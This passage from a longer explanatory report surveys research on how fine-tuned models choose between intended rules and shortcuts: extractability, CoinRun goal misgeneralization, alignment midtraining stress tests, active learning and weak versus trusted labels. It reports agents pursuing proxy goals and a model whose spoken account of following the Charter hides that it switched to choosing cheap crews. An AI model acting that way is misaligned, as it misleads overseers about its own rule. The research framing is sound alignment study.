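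The remedies worked best when the model already favoured the intended rule or had no strong preference. Si and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may work partly by recognising a task learned in pretraining, rather than by learning a new link between inputs and labels. A prompt full of reviews looks like sentiment analysis, and a few contrary labels may not be enough to make the model treat it as a different task. But they could not firmly explain how pretraining produces these preferences.

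The engineer should write "safe" and "dangerous" instead of 1 and 0 and describe the task in words, since neither change requires another label. Explanations are riskier with a weak supervisor. If the engineer explains an approval by praising the clear comment above the code, the student is led to focus on the comment.

Both GPT-3 models are now several generations old, and the researchers chose 16 examples partly because prompts then had little room for more. Newer work suggests that clear wording still helps when examples are few. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a system learned a user's preferences from 10 demonstrations and an instruction with missing words. A language model filled in the gaps, correctly 76.4% of the time on average, and all three learning methods compared did better with the completed instructions. In an example from the technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026),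 demonstrations changed a current model's answer to an ambiguously worded Russian question about how long crows incubate their eggs. With no demonstrations the model gave the number of eggs, with one the breeding season, and with two the incubation period. A single question can't show how common this is.

The engineer needs no new labels to test whether a student follows a suspected rival rule. To check whether it relies on long, confident comments, the engineer deletes or rewrites the comment in a code change and asks for a new verdict. The comment does not affect what the code does, so if the verdict flips, the student is using the comment. This test works only for rival rules the engineer has thought of. Active learning, which uses the model's own uncertainty to pick examples for labelling, may reveal others.

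### Why one rule beats another

A model can represent the right feature, be trained on evidence for it, and still use the wrong one. Researchers trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. It labeled "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences contain the same words. Yet 10% of the training examples with shared words had labels that contradicted this shortcut, and other tests had shown that BERT's internal state carries reliable information about who did what to whom.

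Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, explain such cases with two quantities. The evidence is the share of training examples in which the shortcut appears without the intended feature, so that following the shortcut gives the wrong label. Extractability is how easily a classifier built on the pretrained model learns to detect a feature. They measure it in bits, much like the first sum in the EDL formula, by adding up the classifier's loss as it learns from successive batches of data. A feature that takes fewer bits is easier to extract, so they compare the two features with a ratio:

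relative extractability = bits for the shortcut / bits for the intended feature

A ratio above 1 means the intended feature is the easier one. The hypothesis is that a model needs less evidence to adopt the intended feature when this ratio is higher.

They first tested it with a small network that classified strings of ten numbers. The shortcut was whether the string contained the number 2. When the intended feature was whether the string contained the number 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network learned it perfectly once 0.1% of the 200,000 training examples separated the two features. When the intended feature was whether the first number equals the last, the ratio was about 0.001, and the network failed even when a large share of the examples separated the features.

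The same pattern appeared when they fine-tuned pretrained language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They built 20 datasets of about 2,000 examples, each pairing a grammatical rule with a shortcut such as sentence length, and recorded the smallest share of disambiguating examples at which the model became almost perfect. The correlation between that share and the rule's relative extractability was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another Google model. When the grammatical rule was easier to extract than the shortcut, the models learned it without any disambiguating examples.

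Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation does not show that extractability causes the choice. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence from experiments that changed how easy a feature was to use while holding its reliability fixed. One feature predicted the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut predicted it 85% of the time, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong. Networks relied on the shortcut more than an optimal classifier would. Linear models were nearly free of this bias, a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it, and extra layers made it worse. An image classifier showed a similar effect when the researchers enlarged the object that carried the shortcut.

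The student does not always learn the rule that fits the labels best. This is harmful when it learns a shortcut instead of the intended concept, but it could help when the alternative is imitating the engineer. Imitation fits the labels better because they include the engineer's mistakes. The student might still learn the intended concept if it can extract "is this code safe?" much more easily than "would this engineer approve it?" That is doubtful, because Burns and colleagues warn that models trained on human writing may be very good at predicting human judgements.

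### Reinforcement learning and the amount of pretraining

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, repeated the test with rewards in place of labels. They trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews and rewarded either a positive or a negative continuation, depending on an intended feature of the prompt, such as a rating above 6 out of 10. A shortcut, such as the word "review" before the rating, usually appeared with the intended feature. When the intended feature was the easiest to extract, the model needed no disambiguating prompts to do well where the shortcut appeared alone. As the intended feature got harder to extract, the model needed 1%, then 5%, then 50% of the prompts to be disambiguating.

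Models that learned to ignore the shortcut did not always learn the intended rule. The training set contained no prompts with the intended feature alone, and on most of the harder tasks the models did badly when the test included them. In the hardest case, which depended on counting spaces, training with a large share of disambiguating prompts even lowered the reward on prompts that contained both features. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to write negative text every time. Disambiguating examples of one kind can therefore rule out one shortcut without ruling out another.

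Pretraining also changes which feature a model prefers. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, pretrained 12 versions of the language model RoBERTa on 1 million to 1 billion words and compared them with the public version, which had seen about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each model on 20 ambiguous tasks in which a grammatical feature (such as whether the main verb is in the "-ing" form) and a surface feature (such as whether the sentence contains "the") predicted the label equally well. They then replaced up to 1% of the roughly 10,000 training examples with disambiguating ones and looked for the point where the models began to favor the grammatical rule.

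| Words in pretraining | Disambiguating examples at which the grammatical rule took over |
|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 1% (over 100 examples), if at all |
| 10 million and 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% (30 to 100) |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% (10 to 30) |
| About 30 billion | already partly in use with none |

Most of the models, including many with little pretraining, could detect both grammatical and surface features when a task was unambiguous. They came to prefer grammar much later than they learned to recognise it. Even the public RoBERTa often chose the surface rule. The models easily ignored sentence length but had difficulty ignoring whether the words of a sentence began with capitals.

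On this evidence, a well-pretrained model should need fewer examples to reject a superficial rule. Pretraining gives less protection against the model learning to imitate the engineer's judgment. "Is this safe?" and "would the engineer think this is safe?" both depend on meaning, so a general preference for meaning over surface features doesn't favor either one.

### The coin at the end of the level

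Rewards can leave a goal undecided in the same way. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left, avoids obstacles and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and went competently to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization because the agent keeps its skills in the new levels without pursuing the intended goal.

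The agent still picks up many coins by accident, so its success rate should be compared with a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) reran the experiment, and its trained agent reached the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent also kept moving to the right after it had passed the coin. An engineer could similarly overrate a student by testing it on ordinary changes, where a wrong rule gives mostly right answers.

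When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at a random position in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue the coin, and further randomisation helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level learned to reach coins anywhere.

Similar changes did less in a maze. The agent had to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. Letting the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around the corner helped only a little, and the agent kept using location until the region was quite large. Examples that barely separate two rules may not correct a model that has learned the wrong one. In another maze the reward was a yellow line, and in the test the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It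 chose the gem 89% of the time. The training data fit either choice because it had never separated colour from shape.

The CoinRun agent had two parts, one that estimated future reward and one that chose actions. The reward estimates were highest when the agent stood at the end wall. But when the researchers made the wall passable in a follow-up experiment, the agent walked straight through it in all 114 trials. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin. Someone who trains with a reward model therefore can't confirm that the agent's behaviour follows the intended rule by checking only the reward estimates.

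A share such as 2% does not carry over to small training sets. It amounts to 2,000 levels in the 2023 rerun, which trained on 100,000, but only one code change in the engineer's set.

### Changing the preference before the examples arrive

If a model's prior preference determines what the examples leave open, a developer could try to set that preference first. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines midtraining as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically on more specialised data. In alignment midtraining, the developer uses this phase to train the model on documents, such as memos and articles, about the values or rules it should follow. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the examples, hoping it will interpret them in line with the documents.

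*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier results in favour of the method. Chloe Li and colleagues found that midtraining on a model specification, a document that sets out intended behaviour, can shape what a model learns from later fine-tuning. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that training on documents about a constitution can improve a model's behaviour in situations its fine-tuning did not cover, and that the improvement can last through reinforcement learning.

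The stress test began with a clear case of the effect. Baines and colleagues invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. The dispatcher can follow the Charter, which selects crews by qualifications and whose turn it is, or Coin, which selects the cheapest crew. They trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter, and another copy on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. After general instruction training, both copies received 8,192 examples in which the two rules pick the same crew.

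The researchers then tested both copies on cases where the rules pick different crews. The first followed the Charter 90% of the time and the second followed Coin 92% of the time. The copies had learned opposite rules from the same kind of ambiguous examples, depending on what each had read beforehand. The effect also appeared in models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, but not in one with 4 billion.

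Next, the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases that contradicted the documents. Charter choices in the first copy fell from 90% to 13%, and Coin choices in the second fell from 92% to 46%. More midtraining generally gave only slight protection.

This shows that the learned preference was fragile, but not that the models learned badly. With the 164 replacements, Coin fitted all 8,192 examples and the Charter only 98% of them, so the evidence favoured Coin. The documents had led the models to prefer the Charter when both fitted equally well, but could not outweigh examples that fitted only Coin. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, a strong preference withstood contrary examples that made up half the prompt. But there were only eight contrary examples, and they were given in the prompt rather than in fine-tuning, so either difference could explain why the preference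 held.

A weak supervisor's consistent mistakes can act like those 164 examples. If most of the engineer's labels are ambiguous and the only decisive ones reflect a habit of trusting long comments, that habit may determine what the student learns, even after careful midtraining on security principles. The experiment does not show whether one such label among 50 would be enough to have this effect.

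Asking the model which rule it follows would not have revealed the change. In conversation, the copy that had switched to cheap crews gave answers about the Charter that were about as accurate and favorable as those from the copy trained without contrary examples, which still followed it. The Charter's crew cost about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest on average, and the switched copy chose it less often as the price gap grew. The other copy kept choosing it at every price the researchers tried.

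Documents also only partly replaced examples. The Charter had seven clauses that could decide between crews. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on examples that followed the Charter but used only five of those clauses. On cases decided by the other two, midtraining raised correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions. That is a problem for a supervisor who hopes to describe good behaviour they cannot demonstrate.

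The results come mostly from single training runs in one simple, invented setting, and Baines and colleagues note that AI companies may have better methods. But the team saw a similar weakness with an invented programming language. As fine-tuning went on, models became less likely to use rules missing from the examples.

Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. After supervised fine-tuning, a Gemma 4 model's preference for the Charter on ambiguous tasks was 34 points higher than that of a control model without the documents. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the gap was only 8 points. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the Charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew.

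OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, found a similar loss in a model about the size of its o4-mini. The team trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well and another on the same number about AIs that behave badly, then gave both the same reasoning training. The two copies still differed on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. On tests where the model acted as an agent, neither differed significantly from a third copy that had skipped the documents. In conversation, both behaved at least as well as the third copy, and on one test the documents about bad behaviour helped more than those about good behaviour. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have worked mainly by making the subject of alignment more prominent to the model, however the AIs in them behaved.

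## Choosing which examples to label

The engineer has thousands of unlabelled code changes and time to label 50. A random 50 will often miss the rare changes that separate the intended concept from a rival rule. Choosing the 50 more carefully could make that less likely.

### The active learning loop

Active learning bases that choice on the model's own uncertainty. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, used a standard version of the loop:

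1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on a small starting set of labelled examples.
2. Run it on a large pool of unlabelled examples and record the probability it gives to each possible label.
3. Score every example in the pool with the formula below and take the batch with the highest scores.
4. Get labels for that batch and add them to the training set.
5. Fine-tune the original pretrained model again on the larger set, and repeat until the labelling budget runs out.

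score(x) = − (probability of the model's most likely label for x)

This is the least-confidence rule, a form of uncertainty sampling. If the model gives one change a 97% chance of being safe and another a 55% chance, their scores are −0.97 and −0.55, so the engineer labels the second. Other common measures of uncertainty pick the same examples when there are only two labels.

Developers normally set some labels aside to decide when to stop fine-tuning, but with a set of 50, this takes a significant share away from training. Tamkin and colleagues instead stopped when the training loss had fallen to 0.1% of its starting value, which worked as well as using a separate validation set.

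### Waterbirds

Their clearest result came from Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds edited onto land or water backgrounds. In the training pool, 95% of the birds appeared on the matching background, so a model could classify most of them from the background alone. In the test set only half did, so the background no longer helped predict the type of bird.

With the same number of labels, a pretrained image classifier ended up 11 percentage points more accurate under uncertainty sampling than under random sampling. Accuracy on birds with the wrong background rose by 25 points. The gains on other tasks were smaller:

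| Task | Gain over random sampling | Reduction in labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 11 points | 5 times |
| Naming animals in wildlife-camera photos | 9 points | 1.8 times |
| Spotting people in photos where buildings usually accompany them | 2 points | 1.6 times |
| Predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews | 1 point | 1.3 times |

The last column compares the labels each method needed to reach random sampling's final accuracy.

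Image classifiers that started from random weights gained nothing from the loop, and some did worse with it. A classifier pretrained on a smaller photo collection also failed to beat random sampling on the wildlife photos.

Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps a model detect conflicting features in an image. When a land bird appears over water, the bird points to one label and the background to the other. A model that detects both features is less confident, so the loop selects the image. Mismatched images did make up a much larger share of the selected examples than of the pool. A linear classifier could also separate the combinations of bird and background far more easily using the internal features of a pretrained model than those of a model that wasn't pretrained. The team presents this as a possible mechanism, since pretraining could improve the separation and the choices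 without one causing the other.

Selecting examples could greatly reduce the number of labels needed. If two rules disagree on 5% of all inputs but on half of the selected examples, five selected examples would distinguish them about as reliably as 59 random ones. But a model that already relies heavily on the background would confidently misclassify a land bird over water, so the loop would skip the image that could correct the model.

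### Results with language models

The advantage of active selection has been hard to reproduce in preference training. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained four language models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. In each round, each model wrote several answers to each prompt, and another AI model marked the better answer in the selected pairs. Active selection gave no consistent improvement over random pairs, and each round took about 20 times as long.

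Active selection did help one model, Gemma-2B. When it was trained for harmlessness on randomly chosen pairs, some runs collapsed, and with one judge the average score on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points. With active selection, that score barely changed.

Oh and colleagues think that modern models already know so much, and produce such varied answers, that random pairs are informative enough. The selection rule may also be part of the reason. It first chose the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, but then chose the pairs on which the model had the clearest preference, which is nearly the opposite of choosing those it was least confident about. Random sampling finds plenty of informative examples when they are common, but only 5% of the Waterbirds pool could separate the bird from its background, so Waterbirds was an unusually favourable case for choosing examples deliberately.

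Language models have done better when they choose which example to label next. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes work by Wang and colleagues in which a language model with fixed weights proposed the next material to test, given the results so far. In most settings it found the best material after testing less than 30% of the candidates. One of the four datasets was absent from its pretraining data, so memory alone can't explain the result. But finding the best item in a list is a different goal from learning a rule that holds for new cases, and the method did not measure uncertainty.

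### When the supervisor finds the same examples hard

The main objection to active learning is that the examples a model is least sure of may be the ones the supervisor most often gets wrong. A label on a yes-or-no question carries at most 0.53 bits of information if it is right 90% of the time, 0.12 bits if it is right 70% of the time, and none if it is a coin flip. Active learning could therefore direct the engineer's effort to labels that carry very little information.

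Uy (2026) tested this in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* with simulated errors on three datasets, which covered breast tumours, banknotes and telescope signals. A simple classifier began with 20 correct labels and added 100 more, five at a time. The new labels had an average error rate of up to 30%, and one condition concentrated the errors on difficult examples.

With correct labels, uncertainty sampling beat random sampling by 1.1 to 1.8 points, averaged over the whole run. On the tumour data, errors on difficult examples reduced this advantage more than evenly spread errors did, but this didn't happen on the other two datasets. Averaged over the run, uncertainty sampling was never worse than random sampling on any of the three datasets.

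Uy also tested whether wrong labels do more damage on difficult examples, and found no evidence that they do when comparing runs with about the same share of wrong labels. If the harm comes mainly from collecting more wrong labels, the engineer can keep the selection rule and get better labels for the examples it picks. Uy recommends labelling those examples repeatedly or referring them to an expert.

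A real supervisor might be wrong more consistently than the simulated one. In the simulation, no example had more than a 45% chance of a wrong label, so the correct label was always more likely, even on the hardest cases. But an engineer who trusts long comments might be wrong about nearly every dangerous change that has one. For those changes, more labels from the same engineer would only push the model further toward imitating the engineer's mistakes.

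Evidence is mixed on whether people and models struggle with the same examples. In *dopanim* (2024), a dataset of easily confused animals, people took almost a second longer on average to label images that uncertainty sampling selected than random ones. For language models, *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) compared the questions that thousands of models got wrong with human measures of difficulty, such as school grade and number of reasoning steps, and found only a weak relationship on most datasets. The engineer can check this by having a specialist relabel a few of the changes the model was unsure about and a few random ones, then comparing how often the engineer was wrong in each group.

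Asking more people to label the same example helps with some errors. For *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) paid nine or ten people to label each of 3,000 texts in three datasets. Average accuracy was 74% on news topics, 79% on consumer complaints and 56.5% on film genres. When they trained BERT on these labels, methods that could send a text to several people tended to do better than methods that looked for the single best labeller, although no method was best on every dataset.

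However, all the labellers gave the wrong topic for 89 of the 3,000 news articles. If ten people made mistakes independently at the observed rate, the expected number of such articles would be far below one. Some of the 89 may fit two topics, but the rest suggest that people make the same mistakes. A second engineer with the same training might also trust the long comment, so a majority vote would not replace a specialist.

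### When to send an example to a trusted labeller

If the model is unsure about a change but the engineer can point to the line that makes it dangerous, the engineer's label is probably good enough. If the engineer is unsure too, the change should go to a specialist or stay unlabelled. Writing down a confidence level with each label takes the engineer almost no effort and makes this sorting possible.

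Changes on which the model and the engineer confidently disagree are also worth a specialist's time. Either the model or the engineer must be wrong, but the least-confidence rule never selects these changes.

Some labelling systems already work in a similar way. *DALL* (2026) describes a system that gives people the examples on which the model is least confident and the system's automatic labelling rules disagree most. *From Selection to Generation* (2025), a survey of active learning with language models, describes another in which a language model labels everything, a verifier estimates the quality of each label, and people redo some of the poor ones. *Next Generation Active Learning* (2026) replaces the people with several small language models, treats disagreement between them as a sign of a bad label, and reports results comparable to human labelling. These checks too can miss a mistake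 that all the labellers make, because they catch errors only when the labellers disagree.

### Labelling only the easy examples

The engineer could instead label only the changes they are sure about, so nearly all the labels would be right. This relies on easy-to-hard generalization, in which a student trained on easy examples also does well on hard ones.

Burns and colleagues tested this in 2023 with chess puzzles, whose difficulty ratings come from how human players do on them. They fine-tuned models on correct solutions to puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1,300. The models improved on average, often on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or higher. On puzzles rated 2,000 or more, they did about as well as before fine-tuning, or slightly worse.

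For language tasks, the team called a question easy if even small models could reliably answer it. Accuracy generally rose as they included harder questions in a training set of fixed size, although large models often did well after training on easy questions alone. Training on easy questions looked more effective when GPT-4 judged the difficulty, but the team cautioned that noise in those judgements might have helped by letting some hard questions into the easy set.

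Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, were more optimistic. They measured the supervision gap recovered, or SGR, using accuracy on hard questions:

SGR = (accuracy with easy examples − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with hard examples − accuracy with none)

The gap here is measured from the strong model's performance without any examples, whereas PGR is measured from the weak supervisor's performance. With up to ten easy examples in its prompt, Llama-2 70B recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap on school science, college science, general knowledge and arithmetic word problems. The researchers concluded that the examples bring out knowledge the model already has, since ten school questions can't teach it college physics. They could not rule out that the test questions had appeared in the model's pretraining data.

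Easy examples did even better when the researchers accounted for labeling costs and errors. When a hard label cost twice as much as an easy one, spending the same budget on easy labels usually gave higher accuracy on hard questions. On the science questions, easy labels with 10% errors were also better than an equal number of hard labels with 20% errors. But easy examples helped less when they were much easier than the test questions. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

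### Newer results on easy training

Kordi and colleagues found much narrower generalization. They estimated the difficulty of each question from the results of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability of the model − difficulty of the question))

Researchers divided each of six benchmarks into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. When the training examples were much easier or much harder than the test examples, accuracy sometimes fell below what the model had scored with no fine-tuning.

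Part of the conflict with Hase and colleagues comes from different meanings of "easy". Questions that people find easy can be hard for a model, so a set of human-easy questions probably covers a wide range of model difficulty. The engineer would choose changes that are clear to a person, and these may cover more of that range than the narrow groups that Kordi and colleagues used.

The training method also seems to matter. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), Qwen models trained on 802 simpler problems improved on harder ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, and a form of reinforcement learning did best. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) tested a method in which a teacher model gives feedback on the student's own answers. Training on only very easy or only very hard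 mathematics problems worked, but generally less well than on a mixture.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a case close to the engineer's. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. With Llama 3.1 70B, the probe ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time. Methods that learned without labels from a pool of at least 99% safe commands reached at most 75%. With the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe trained on number comparisons scored 67%.

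The same approach failed when another feature stood out more than truth. When the probe trained on easy examples classified political statements as true or false, its predictions matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The easy examples compared numbers and had no political content, so their labels could not have ruled out political leaning as the feature the probe learned.

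This is the main weakness of easy labels for the engineer. They add few mistakes for the student to copy, but as with the diamond in the vault, they don't distinguish predicting the truth from predicting the engineer's opinion. The student's predictions on the hard changes therefore depend on which of the two it already favored.

### Examples with both an easy and a hard pattern

An easy example may be much more useful if it also contains a problem that the supervisor would miss. Suppose a code change stores a password in plain text and also passes unchecked user input to a database through several functions. The engineer notices the password and correctly marks the change unsafe. A strong student can also detect the database problem, so it can learn to associate that problem with the label "unsafe". It can then flag a later change that has only the database problem, even though the engineer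 would have approved that change.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) uses this idea to explain how students surpass their supervisors. In its model, an example can contain an easy pattern that both supervisor and student can use, a hard pattern that only the student can use, or both. Weak labels are mostly right when the easy pattern is present and unreliable when only the hard one is. The student therefore has to learn the hard pattern from examples that contain both, and the share of such examples is called the overlap density.

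Nobody labels examples by the patterns they contain, so the researchers estimate the groups as follows:

1. Have the weak supervisor label the pool and record its confidence in each label.
2. Sort the examples by confidence and use a statistical test to find the point where the level shifts. Treat the examples below it as hard-only.
3. Represent each example as a vector. For each remaining example, calculate its inner product with every hard-only example, ignore the signs, and keep the largest value. This is its overlap score.
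4. Find the point where the overlap scores shift. Treat the examples above it as overlapping and the rest as easy-only.

In other words, the method looks for examples that the supervisor labels with confidence but that resemble the ones it finds difficult.

Shin and colleagues tested this with Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B on 19 datasets, varying the share of apparent overlap examples in the training set. The students' accuracy generally rose with that share. Students could do worse than their supervisors when there were too few overlap examples or the method detected them poorly. In the best cases, students nearly matched a strong model trained on correct labels. In simulated data, where the researchers knew the true groups, most of the gain came on hard-only examples, as the theory predicts.

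They also propose a way to choose between several sources of data, such as code from different teams. After sampling each source once, the method keeps sampling whichever has the highest score:

score = share of overlap examples found so far + √(2 ln T / n)

T is the total number of rounds and n is the number of times the method has sampled that source. The second term is large for sources with few samples, so an unlucky first batch does not rule a source out. This improved accuracy over random choice on some datasets. But the researchers had used their own detection method to build one source with 90% overlap and another with 10%, and real sources may not differ as much.

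Another weakness of the approach is that when both patterns predict the label, the student can learn the easy one and ignore the other. The networks that Hermann and colleagues studied similarly relied too much on the stronger signal. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that their two-pattern model is simpler than most real data. With a human supervisor, the first step also takes time, because the engineer has to look at each change to say how confident they are.

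### Matching the strategy to the labeller

Overlap detection and active learning can lead to opposite choices. A model will often be confident about the change with both the password and the database problem, so least-confidence sampling would skip it, while overlap detection would select it. Least-confidence sampling may select a change with only the database problem, but overlap detection would avoid it because the engineer would probably mislabel it. If a specialist labeled that change instead, it could be one of the most useful in the pool, so the choice of examples depends heavily on who will label them.

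| Strategy | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Informative examples are common, or the engineer needs a representative set | Missing rare examples that separate two rules |
| Least confidence, labelled by the engineer | The engineer can judge the examples that confuse the model | Collecting the engineer's mistakes |
| Least confidence, labelled by a specialist | Rare, difficult cases matter and trusted labels are available | Missing cases where the model is confident and wrong |
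| Easy examples only | The model probably has the ability already, and the engineer is reliable only on clear cases | Leaving truth and imitation undecided on hard cases |
| Overlap examples | Clear cases often contain subtler signs of the same problem | Poor detection, or a student that learns only the easy pattern |

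## Dividing a budget between a few good labels and many poor ones

A specialist's label costs far more than the engineer's. If two specialists spend a day on one code change, a single trusted label takes 16 hours of skilled work. If the engineer needs ten minutes per change, they could produce 96 weak labels in the same 16 hours. A company with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on each kind.

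Mallen and Belrose, both at EleutherAI, measured this trade-off in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024). They kept the basic design of Burns and colleagues, in which a small model takes the human's place, and added a price for each label.

### Training on weak labels first, then trusted ones

They used seven yes-or-no tasks made from standard language datasets, such as answering science questions, judging whether a sentence is grammatical and picking a sensible ending for a story. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5 0.5B, fine-tuned on 8,000 correctly labelled examples of each task. The strong student was Llama 3 8B, and the datasets' own answers served as trusted labels. Training had two stages:

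1. Fine-tune the student on weak labels.
2. Fine-tune it further on trusted labels for a different set of examples.

If the whole budget went on one kind of label, the stage that used the other kind was skipped. Each stage ended when the student stopped improving on a validation set, and the labels in that set counted towards the budget.

A trusted label cost $1 and a weak label $0.10, in an invented currency where $1 stands for whatever a trusted label really costs. A budget of $257 therefore buys 257 trusted labels or 2,570 weak ones. The budget leaves out the 8,000 correct labels that trained the supervisor. That is reasonable if the supervisor stands for a person who already has some expertise, but a developer who had to build a weak labelling model would need to pay for those labels too.

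### Three regimes

Averaged over five of the tasks, the student did best with only weak labels at budgets up to $64, with a mixture at $256 and $512, and with only trusted labels at $1,024 and above. Mallen and Belrose call these the quantity-dominant, mixed and quality-dominant regimes.

They come from diminishing returns. Each further label of either kind helps less than the one before, but weak labels stop helping at a lower accuracy. If a mixture is best, the last dollar spent on each kind must bring the same gain, since otherwise it would pay to move money from one to the other:

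(gain from one more weak label) / $0.10 = (gain from one more trusted label) / $1

With a budget of $64, the student is still learning quickly from weak labels, and ten of them teach it more than one trusted label. A few hundred dollars is enough for the student to learn most of what weak labels can teach it, with money left over. But it isn't enough to train the student fully on trusted labels alone, so it is better to start with weak labels. With $1,024 or more, trusted labels alone can train the student nearly fully, and money spent on weak labels goes toward progress that the trusted labels would have produced anyway.

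Systematic errors probably explain why adding more weak labels eventually stops helping. If the errors were random, ten labels that are each right 70% of the time would carry about 1.2 bits of information, slightly more than the one bit in a trusted label, so on this rough count weak labels would remain the better buy at any budget. In the experiment, thousands of weak labels took the student to about 74%, while 4,000 trusted labels took it to 87%. We would expect this if the extra weak labels repeated the same mistakes. The accuracy figures can't confirm that explanation, though, because Mallen and Belrose did not sort the student's mistakes by whether the supervisor had also made them.

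### What $257 buys

The closest comparison covers three of the tasks, on which guessing would score 50%. The label counts below follow from the best split for ordinary two-stage training and are approximate because the published splits are rounded to the nearest tenth.

| Budget | Weak labels | Trusted labels | Accuracy | With a two-example prompt | With uncertainty sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
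| $17 | 170 | 0 | 60% | 63% | 60% |
| $65 | 650 | 0 | 70% | 75% | 70% |
| $257 | 1,220 | 135 | 77% | 77% | 79% |
| $1,025 | 420 | 980 | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0 | 4,097 | 87% | 88% | 87% |

With a $257 budget, nine out of ten labels were weak, but they cost slightly less than half of the total. The weak labels cost about $122 and the trusted labels $135.

The results at other prices show roughly how well each kind of label would have done alone. When weak labels cost $0.50, the best accuracy at $257 was 63%. The options included spending everything on trusted labels, so 257 trusted labels could not have done better than 63%. When weak labels cost $0.01, the student reached 74% on a budget of $65, enough for 6,500 of them. The mixture therefore beat both, although it led weak labels alone by about three points and results varied by one or two points between runs.

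With a budget of $257, lowering the price of weak labels to $0.01 each left the best accuracy at 77%, which suggests that the student had already learned what it could from them. When the labels came from a better weak supervisor, the larger Qwen1.5 4B, training on weak labels alone was more effective and the advantage of mixing in good labels shrank.

The boundary at $1,024 is approximate. On these three tasks, the best split at $1,025 still included about 420 weak labels, costing $42. It scored 82%, compared with 80% for trusted labels alone, a difference within the noise.

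### A short prompt and a better choice of examples

Mallen and Belrose's cheapest improvement was to put two labelled examples in the prompt before every case, both during fine-tuning and at test time. This raised accuracy by five points at $65 and by one or two points at the largest budgets. They think the examples make the task more salient to the model, so that it needs less fine-tuning. The quality of the fine-tuning labels mattered a lot, but it hardly mattered whether the labels in the prompt were weak or trusted. An engineer who has only one or two trusted labels should therefore not use them up in the prompt.

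Prompting without fine-tuning was the best method only at the smallest budgets. With $5, the price of 50 weak labels, it scored 58%, and a larger budget did not raise its score.

Uncertainty sampling, which spends the trusted labels on the examples the student is least sure of, helped most when the budget covered some trusted labels but not many. It added two points at $257. At $65 the best plan had no trusted labels to allocate, and by $1,025 the benefit had gone. The specialists also have to wait for the first stage of training to finish before anyone knows which examples to send them. Adding a confidence loss, a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, did not help.

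### Larger models need fewer trusted labels

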